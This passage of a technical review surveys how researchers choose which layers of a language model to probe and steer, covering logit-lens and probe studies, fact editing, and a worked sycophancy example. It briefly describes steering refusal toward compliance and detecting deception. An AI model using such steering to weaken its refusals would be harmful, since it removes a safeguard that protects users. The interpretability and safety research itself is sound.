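Truthfulness is almost as easy to read at layer 28 as at layer 10, but steering it has nearly stopped working by layer 28. Sentiment steering is weak at layer 10 and strong from layer 16 onwards, although sentiment's AUROC barely changes. In all three models, AUROC for each concept varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth onwards.

The layer with the highest AUROC was still a reasonable choice. Across the three models and two concepts, steering there produced 68 to 94% of the effect at the best of the ten layers. But choosing a layer slightly away from the AUROC peak could lose most of the effect. In the 48-layer Gemma model, AUROC for truthfulness peaked at 0.971 at layer 24, where the steering effect was 0.381. At layer 27, the next one in the sweep, AUROC was still 0.964 but the effect was only 0.046. Sadeghi and Becker kept the steering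 strength fixed relative to the length of the activations, so a different strength might change the ranking of the layers.

The depth sweep also confirmed that the best directions for steering are closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing. This was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept when directions were compared at equal side effects on unrelated text, although the ranges for steering and probing sometimes overlapped.

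This result concerns directions within a layer, but it can affect the choice of layer. At the main layer in each model, steering along the best probing direction for truthfulness was only 21 to 64% as strong as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well. A researcher who uses a Fisher projection to find a layer where the concept is clear, then steers along the same direction, could wrongly reject a good layer.

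### Is the answer already visible to the output matrix?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens to measure clarity more directly in terms of the model's output. At each layer, it counts how often the correct next token already ranks first, which requires no training.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. The prompts came from five families:

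- arithmetic, such as "2 + 5 ="
- geography, such as "Paris is the capital of"
- sequences, such as the days of the week
- word changes, such as plurals and opposites
- analogies.

Each family was steered toward one target answer, such as "November" for sequences. The mean difference in activations between prompts with that answer and the other prompts was added to the activations for the other prompts. The effect was measured as the rise in the target's probability.

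Lens accuracy was zero for all five families up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect followed a similar curve. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect over layers within a family was 0.63 to 0.92. For four of the five families in Gemma, the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the steering effect that an exhaustive search found.

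#### Why the probe was a poor guide

A logistic regression probe scored above 93% at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The paper's explanation is that activations with 2,304 dimensions give a classifier enough freedom to separate any two groups. But this can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, which was measured by cross-validation on prompts the probe had not trained on.

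Unequal class sizes may matter more. If the probe separated target prompts from the rest, as the comparison implies, only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts belonged to the target class. A classifier that always predicted "not November" would be right 98% of the time, and the same approach would be right 90% of the time for geography and 88% for arithmetic. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence that the early layers contained the answer.

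The steering effect at the probe's best layer also varied by family. It was 1% of the best steering effect for sequences, 40% for geography and 87% for arithmetic. The paper omits the other two families from this comparison because they had fewer than ten target prompts.

#### Why the lens works

The paper explains the lens's success by what the steering vector does at the output. Let C(h) be the token scores that the logit lens gives for an activation h. If C is roughly linear, adding a vector d gives

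C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Steering towards a token should therefore work when C(d) gives that token a high score. For a vector meant to distinguish Europe from Asia, the target token ranked third in the vocabulary, and steering raised its probability by 20 percentage points. For odd and even numbers, the target ranked below 15,000th, and steering raised its probability by less than one percentage point. Lens accuracy is high when the layer already represents the answers in a form that the output matrix can decode, though it doesn't measure C(d) directly.

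Answers can be available long before they take this form. The paper also trained a small network to correct each activation before applying the output matrix. For sequences, this recovered most answers from layer 1, while the plain lens did not exceed 10% accuracy until layer 19. The paper interprets the delay as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but a linear correction can also recover some of the answers the plain lens misses. For geography at layer 22, a tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer, raised accuracy from 26% to 70%.

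#### Geography and the last layer

The original rule failed for geography because lens accuracy was highest at layer 25, the last one. Steering there had only 0.1% of the effect of steering at layer 22, the best layer. Gemma's last layer is unusual in other ways too. For arithmetic, a small random change to the activations altered the output about 3.5 times as much at layer 25 as at layer 24. With the last layer excluded, steering at the layer chosen by lens accuracy matched the best result for geography as well.

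However, always steering at layer 24 did nearly as well. It gave 100% of the best effect for sequences and analogies, nearly 100% for word changes, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. For these tasks in this model, most of the benefit came from choosing a late layer, and using the lens to pick the layer added a little more.

#### Is depth the real explanation?

Lens accuracy and steering effects both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. The paper's partial correlation, which controls for layer number, was 0.507 over the 130 combinations of layer and family. The correlation remained significant in four of the five families when each was analyzed separately. The exception was again geography, at 0.372.

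The control only partly answers the objection. It removes a straight-line trend, but both curves stay near zero for most of the network and then rise steeply. Two unrelated curves with that shape would still correlate after the correction. Neighbouring layers are also similar, so the 130 points are not independent. A second test shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family 10,000 times, and no shuffle matched the observed correlation. But shuffling also removes the depth trend, so this test can't show whether that trend produced the correlation.

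Comparing concepts instead of layers avoids part of the problem. In each of five models, a concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. The comparison covered 23 or 24 two-answer families, such as metal and wood. Many of these concepts scored near zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The lens can therefore help predict whether simple steering is likely to work at all.

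All these answers are single tokens. For longer answers, the paper suggests using the first token or averaging over all the tokens, but it does not test either systematically.

### Why do some tasks favour middle layers and others late ones?

In the same paper, steering prompts about London towards "Paris" had no effect at layer 13, the middle of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 22, it changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". But for the Llama 2 behaviours described earlier, steering worked best around layer 13 of 32 and became much weaker from about layer 17.

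The residual stream suggests an explanation. If a researcher adds d at layer ℓ, the final activation changes by d plus Δ, where Δ is the change in everything that the later layers add. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the score of token t changes by

U_t · d + U_t · Δ.

The first term is a direct effect on the output, and the second is an indirect effect that depends on how later layers process the vector.

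When the target is "Paris" for every prompt, the direct effect is enough. It works best at late layers, where the mean difference already points towards that token. Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiment is similar, because the list of positive words is the same for every review.

In a multiple-choice test of behaviour, the correct letter, meaning the one whose answer shows the behaviour, changes from question to question. Suppose the vector directly adds 2 to the score of A relative to B. This helps by 2 when A is correct and hurts by 2 when B is, so if each letter is correct half the time, the average direct effect is zero. Any average improvement has to come from Δ, so the vector must be added before later layers match the behaviour to a letter. A vector added after the last layer has no Δ, so it can't improve the average.

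Truthfulness probably works much the same way, because true answers to different questions share few words. In the earliest layers, the mean difference may mostly reflect wording, or later layers may remove the added vector or have little response to it. This leaves a range of middle layers where the vector represents the concept and enough layers remain to apply it.

This account explains the broad pattern, but no single experiment has tested it across all these tasks. It also shows why "behaviour" is too loose a category. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested refusal in a 16-layer Llama model by measuring the probability that the model would comply, and steering worked well from layer 8 to layer 15. Compliant replies often begin with similar words whatever the request, so a vector added at a late layer can directly make those words more likely.

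For refusal, too, steering tended to have more effect at layers where the concept was clearer. The share of harmful and harmless prompts that the refusal direction separated had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. This evidence is limited because the experiment steered only eight layers, four of them among the first six, where steering had almost no effect.

### Reading a speaker's sex does not fix transcription errors

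Speech recognition is a harder test, because the property researchers can read differs from the outcome they want to improve. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They trained probes on the input and all 24 layers of each model's encoder. They then steered the activations for recordings from a higher-error group towards the average activation of a lower-error group, and checked whether the transcripts improved.

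In Whisper, probe accuracy for a speaker's sex or gender had essentially no rank correlation with the steering benefit across layers (0.004). The probe was best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. In HuBERT, the correlation for age was 0.64, and the probe was best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. Probe accuracy was therefore useful for choosing a layer to steer only in the HuBERT case.

The zero correlation is hard to interpret because the benefits of steering were so small that the ranking of layers could be mostly noise. Among the steering vectors that the team retested, the largest reduction in a group's word error rate was from 11.96% to 11.27%, for Spanish speakers in HuBERT, and it was based on only 36 recordings. For sex and gender in Whisper, the clearest reductions were around 0.2 percentage points.

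Other results give stronger evidence that changing how a model represents a concept does not guarantee a change in task performance. In the third model, Wav2Vec2, adding a vector at layer 4 raised the share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the error rate rose only slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the share was about 40% with or without steering, so later layers had undone most of the change, which a plot of only the next layer would not show.

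### Where toxic words are most visible

Within a layer, the component where a concept is clearest may also be the wrong one to change. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) developed OmniLens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each recording point. They used it at six types of recording point, including the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLPs. For each type, they measured how often the lens predicted toxic words, then subtracted a toxicity direction there and measured how toxic the model's text was.

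In a model with 8 billion parameters, MLP outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens, but changing them reduced toxic text the most. MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, but changing them made the text more toxic. The rank correlation between visibility and intervention effect was −0.43. With only six component types to rank, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 40% of the time. These two cases are useful counterexamples, but they don't show that visible components are generally worse targets.

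Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that the lens was a fairly good guide for questions that require a model to recall one fact to find another. They helped the models by adding the missing intermediate information to the residual stream. Adding it at the layer OmniLens selected gave 61% of the largest possible improvement in the 8-billion-parameter model and 82% in a 70-billion-parameter model. Adding it at the final layer gave 34% and 66%, respectively.

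These figures come from a strong intervention. The team chose that strength because the best layer was then inside the network rather than at the end. The best layer in a sweep can therefore depend on the strength used.

### The best layer moves between models and behaviours

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared the best steering layers for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj first steered at every layer in both the positive and negative directions, then tested eight strengths at each layer in a nine-layer window around the best one. Within each layer, all seven steering vectors had the same length.

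| Model | Layers in the model | Best layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layers for different behaviours were close together within each model. In Llama 2, layer 11 was best for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five. The best layers differed more between models. Steering Qwen2.5 at 40 to 50% depth, based on the Llama or Mistral results, would have been several layers too early. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best layer was later in a newer Qwen model (14 of 32) than in Llama (10 of 32).

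Raj chose the layers with multiple-choice questions, and the results did not always hold for open-ended answers. An AI judge scored these answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Sycophancy rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The study did not repeat the layer sweep with open-ended answers, so it can't show whether another layer would have worked better.

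### The best layer moves between inputs

A layer that is best on average can be a poor choice for an individual prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) first demonstrates this with a tiny invented network that has four possible inputs. Steering works best at the first layer for two of the inputs and at the second layer for the other two.

They then tested 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about personality and AI risk in two real models. For each question, they measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. They call this slope "steerability".

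In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer for its dataset. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40 layers, the average distance was 6.5. Using each question's best layer would have increased steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

Those gains are an upper limit, because finding each question's best layer required steering at every layer and knowing the target answer. Taking the largest of 32 or 40 values also produces a gain when the values vary erratically. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network, W2S, to predict the best layer from the text of a new prompt. With mean-difference vectors, W2S improved average steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. The share of Llama questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%.

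The best layer to change varies from question to question. If a plot of a whole dataset shows groups at layer 14, that layer might be a good choice for the average question, but the plot can't identify which questions need layer 10 or layer 20 instead.

Le and Le report that small changes in wording can also shift the layer LayerNavigator selects by up to 17 positions. This figure does not measure shifts in the best layer for steering. To check the selections, they steered at every layer and compared LayerNavigator's choice with the layer that worked best.

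The main results cover three models and three behaviours. With the original wording of the training prompts, the score selected a layer within two of the best for mean-difference vectors in eight of the nine combinations. After Le and Le reworded the prompts to make steering fail, the average distance from the best layer was still no more than 3.3 layers in Llama-3.2-3B, but in Qwen3-14B it grew from one or two layers to between 9 and 17.

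However, a layer close to the best one may not work much better than other middle layers. In TopoSteer's comparison, LayerNavigator only slightly outperformed random choice.

### Does changing the output show where a concept is?

Researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to edit facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that a fact should be edited in the layer where the model stores it. The tests used 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the country that Paris is in.

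The study used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts. This method adds noise to the tokens that name the subject, restores the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. To edit facts, the study used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer.

Editing the layer where tracing located a fact worked no better than editing other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the tracing results had a slightly negative correlation with editing success (−0.13).

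Much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably reflects how badly the last layer did, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, measures of success and models. When they designed an editing task that closely matched the tracing procedure, tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

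This problem affects causal tracing as well as plots and probes. Causal tracing intervenes in the model's computation, but it did not identify the best place for a different kind of intervention.

Changing a model's behavior by editing one location does not prove that the concept is there either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) revisits an experiment on truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to select the 16 heads where true and false answers were easiest to tell apart. Steering these heads with mean differences produced much better answers than steering random sets of 16 heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This seemed to be good evidence that the selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

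Wang and Veitch then replaced the mean difference with a vector trained to make truthful answers more likely. With this method, random heads were often as effective as the selected ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning attention across the whole model. The researchers also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the fine-tuning, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

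Part of the original advantage may therefore have come from how the team made the vectors. The probe and the mean difference use the same activations. Where the two classes barely differ, the probe does badly and the mean difference is mostly noise, so steering with it fails too. A trained vector doesn't require the classes to be separate already at that location. Finding a layer where the classes are clearly separated matters more for steering with mean differences than for training the intervention.

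The experiment tested heads rather than whole layers, and the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The trained vector may also have produced truthful answers through a mechanism that the original model did not use. If so, its success at a random head would show that the model can be changed there without showing that the model represents truth there.

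## How should a layer be chosen in practice?

Recent studies choose layers by quite different rules, partly because some aim to detect a behaviour and others to change it.

### Rules from recent studies

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose separate layers for detection and steering in a 32-layer Llama model. They studied deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness, meaning whether a conversation could have serious real-world consequences.

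To choose a detection layer, they averaged each training example's activations over the relevant tokens and computed the mean-difference direction at every layer. They then measured each direction's AUROC by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and scores each part with a direction computed from the other four. They kept both members of a contrast pair in the same part, so no prompt was scored with a direction computed partly from its near-identical partner. They chose the layer with the highest AUROC, taking the earliest if several tied.

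To choose layers for steering, one study added the mean difference at one layer at a time and measured how far this moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour. It then used the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

| Behaviour | Detection layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
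| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, a search near the detection layer would have missed the steering layers completely. However, the measure may favour early layers because the team steered only the transcript's tokens. The model answered at a later token, so the vector had to be added before attention carried the information there. Steering the chosen layers often changed the model's judgement of a transcript but not what it wrote, so another block of layers might have been better for changing its replies.

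Preferring the earliest layer matters when many layers nearly tie. For deception, for example, AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered an 80-layer Llama model towards joy or anger by adding a vector at the three layers where probe accuracy rose most from the previous layer. This assumes that steering works best where the information appears. They used three layers because the largest single rise could be due to chance. Human raters scored the emotional tone of the joyful sentences at 7.3 out of 10 and the angry ones at 1.1, but the angry sentences were barely coherent. The experiment did not test other layers, so it doesn't show that this rule is better than any other.

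The rises in accuracy are also noisy. The model classified only 223 joy examples correctly, which leaves a balanced test set of about 90 examples for joy and anger. If a probe is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so smaller rises could easily be chance. The three largest rises may also occur at layers that are far apart.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested steering at each candidate layer instead of ranking the layers first. They searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 for methods that add a vector. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, then kept the one that worked best on validation examples. For methods that add a vector to a 32-layer model, this means testing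 nine layers at six non-zero strengths each, or 54 combinations.

The range is based on the assumption that good layers lie in the middle. It would have included the best layers for all seven behaviours in Raj's four models, but not the late layer that worked best for steering Gemma-2-2B towards "Paris".

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) steered every layer where the mean difference classified examples with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive examples that a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. The threshold is low, because labelling every example as positive passes it if 54% of the examples show the behaviour.

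They also computed the score on the same data they used to compute the direction, so chance differences between the classes could raise a layer's score above the threshold.

### Choosing layers for sparse autoencoders

Some teams train SAEs at every layer instead of choosing one first. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team did this for seven models and then looked for the best layer for detecting toxic text. For each SAE feature, they took the share of toxic texts that activated it and subtracted the share of clean texts that did. They chose the layer containing the feature with the largest difference.

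The team used 4,000 examples per language to find the features and another 1,000 to test them. The chosen layer was usually the best or close to it. Combining features from several layers helped most in languages where no single layer gave a strong signal. The rule suits concepts that one feature captures well, but it could miss a concept spread over many features.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that groups layers with similar activations and trains one SAE per group instead of one per layer. This saves training time but may miss a small feature that only one layer in a group adds.

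Probes can help rule out layers before any SAE training. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results for an SAE and a linear probe at each of the 40 layers of an image model. The SAEs reconstructed the early layers very easily, but the probes on those layers could not classify images, so easy reconstruction is a poor reason to choose a layer.

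### Why the best of 32 layers looks better than it is

Suppose a researcher tests a probe at 32 layers on the same 100 contrast pairs, and its true accuracy is 80% at every layer. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 results would on average be 2.07 standard errors above the true value. The researcher would report an accuracy of about 88% for a layer that is no better than the others, and that layer would score about 80% on new data.

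Real errors are correlated, because the layers are similar and are tested on the same pairs. With a correlation of 0.8 between every two layers, the overstatement falls from 8 points to about 4. Trying more settings increases the overstatement. Five steering strengths per layer give 160 results to choose from, which raises it to about 11 points if the errors are independent.

The selection bias is small when there is plenty of data. Bajwa and Poesio used at least 1,000 training examples per class for sycophancy and high-stakes awareness. At the chosen layers, AUROC for sycophancy fell only from 0.940 in cross-validation to 0.928 on held-out examples, and for high-stakes awareness it rose from 0.949 to 0.962. AUROC dropped much more on different kinds of text, to 0.802 for sycophancy about arithmetic and 0.737 for high-stakes awareness in real conversations. Testing on held-out examples from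 the same dataset removes the selection bias, but it doesn't show that the layer will work on other text.

A layer can be poorly chosen even when its final score comes from separate test data. Siu and colleagues kept half of their data for the final test, so choosing the best setting did not inflate their reported scores. But for hallucinations that contradict the text in the prompt, they had at most 94 validation examples for choosing among all the settings, so a lead of a few points could be due to chance.

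### Why keep a band of layers?

A band of adjacent layers is a safer choice than a single layer because small differences between neighbours are hard to measure. If layer 14 is truly one point better than layer 15 and the standard error of the difference is two points, layer 15 will score higher 31% of the time. Keeping both for the next test avoids discarding the better layer.

Whether to steer all the layers in the band at once is a separate decision, because the added vectors can accumulate in the residual stream. Bajwa and Poesio steered five layers, adding at each one a vector as long as the distance between the class averages. Together, these vectors could move the activations by several times that distance. For sycophancy, the replies scored 9.7 out of 10 for coherence at half this strength but 2.9 at full strength. Choi and Weber report that steering a large fraction of the layers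 always produced incoherent text.

### A worked example with 500 contrast pairs

Suppose a researcher wants to make a model less sycophantic. The model has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The researcher uses 500 contrast pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question from a user with a mistaken belief, but one ends with a reply that agrees with the user and the other with a reply that corrects them. The numbers below are invented, except those credited to a study.

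The purpose should be settled before choosing a layer, because it determines the final test. Here the aim is to change the model's replies, so the test has to measure replies. For a detector, it would be accuracy on new conversations, and for finding where the model computes sycophancy, it would be patching.

The researcher splits the pairs into three sets, with 300 for computing directions and ranking layers, 100 for choosing a layer and strength, and 100 for the final test. All pairs about the same fact go in the same set.

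The best token position depends on where the difference appears in the text. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies differed mainly at the end, and the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.976 at the last token, compared with 0.928 when averaged over the reply. For high-stakes awareness, the average did better, with 0.962 compared with 0.885 at the last token. The researcher therefore saves both the last-token and average activations, taken from the residual stream after each layer because the steering vector will be applied there.

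Running the model once on each of the 1,000 prompts gives activations at all 32 layers. Storing them at 16-bit precision takes 262 megabytes for each token position. If the GPU processes 50 prompts per second, the runs take 20 seconds.

The researcher uses the 300 pairs to make a PCA plot and a mean-difference histogram for each layer, then checks them for chance patterns and nuisance features such as length and last word. Sycophancy needs a separate control, because the sycophantic and honest groups may differ only in whether the reply agrees with the user. The researcher therefore adds replies that agree with a user who is right and checks that they fall on the honest side. Bajwa and Poesio included such replies in their training data, but acknowledge that they did not check separately whether their probes separated sycophantic agreement from agreement with a user who is right.

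To shortlist a band of layers, the researcher uses cross-validation to measure how often the sycophantic prompt in a pair scores higher than the honest one at each layer. This share rises from 71% at layer 9 to 94% at layer 12, peaks at 96% at layer 15, and stays at 94% or above through layer 24. The standard error at the peak is 1.1 percentage points, so there is little reason to prefer layer 15 to layer 12 or 24 for detection.

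For steering, the start of this plateau is probably a better choice, because a concept often stays readable many layers past the point where steering stops working. The researcher shortlists layers 10 to 14 and adds layers 4, 7, 18, 22 and 26 as a check, since the best steering layers may lie well outside that range.

To choose a layer on held-out data, the researcher removes the replies from the 100 selection pairs and has the steered model answer the questions. Testing five steering strengths at each of the five shortlisted layers produces 2,500 answers, and testing one moderate strength at each of the five check layers produces another 500. If a check layer does better than the shortlisted layers, the researcher widens the search before using the final test questions.

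To confirm the result, the researcher compares the chosen setting on the last 100 questions with no steering, a random vector of the same length, and the sycophancy vector at a middle layer fixed in advance, which takes 400 answers in total. The researcher should also test unrelated questions, because steering can have surprising side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered models to reduce hallucinations, the models' political views shifted by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

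| Step | With a shortlist | With a full sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Save activations | 1,000 runs | 1,000 runs |
| Make plots and scores | Uses saved activations | Not needed |
| Try layers and strengths | 3,000 answers | 16,000 answers |
| Final test | 400 answers | 400 answers |

### When does the projection save work?

With multiple-choice answers, the full sweep of 16,000 runs takes just over five minutes at 50 prompts per second, which is probably less time than a person needs to study 32 plots. The sweep is the better choice in this case, because it also finds good layers that the plots would have excluded. The plots are still useful for checking the contrast pairs.

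Generating written replies takes longer. If each reply has 200 tokens and the GPU generates 1,000 tokens per second, the full sweep takes 53 minutes and the shortlist takes 10. That saving is modest if another model grades the replies, but if a person grades them at 30 seconds each, the shortlist cuts grading time from 133 hours to 25.

Limiting the search to a band of five layers rules out many more options when the researcher wants to steer three layers together, because the band contains only 10 possible sets of three, compared with 4,960 in the whole model.

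A shortlist also saves a lot of work when each layer needs a new SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SAEs trained on 500 million tokens at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Storing those activations at 16-bit precision would take about 4.1 terabytes for one layer and 131 terabytes for all 32.

The layers that existing SAEs cover most fully may not be on the shortlist. The four depths that McDougall and colleagues cover most fully would correspond to about layers 8, 16, 21 and 27 in this model, all outside the band from 10 to 14. Their suite also has SAEs with 16,000 or 256,000 features at every layer, and one of these at a suitable layer may be more useful than one with more features elsewhere.

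The plots can't rule out earlier layers as the place where the model computes sycophancy, because attention may have brought the information from another token. Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately at one token position takes 6,400 runs for 100 prompts and all 32 layers, or about two minutes at the same speed, so it makes sense to start by testing every layer at a few important positions.
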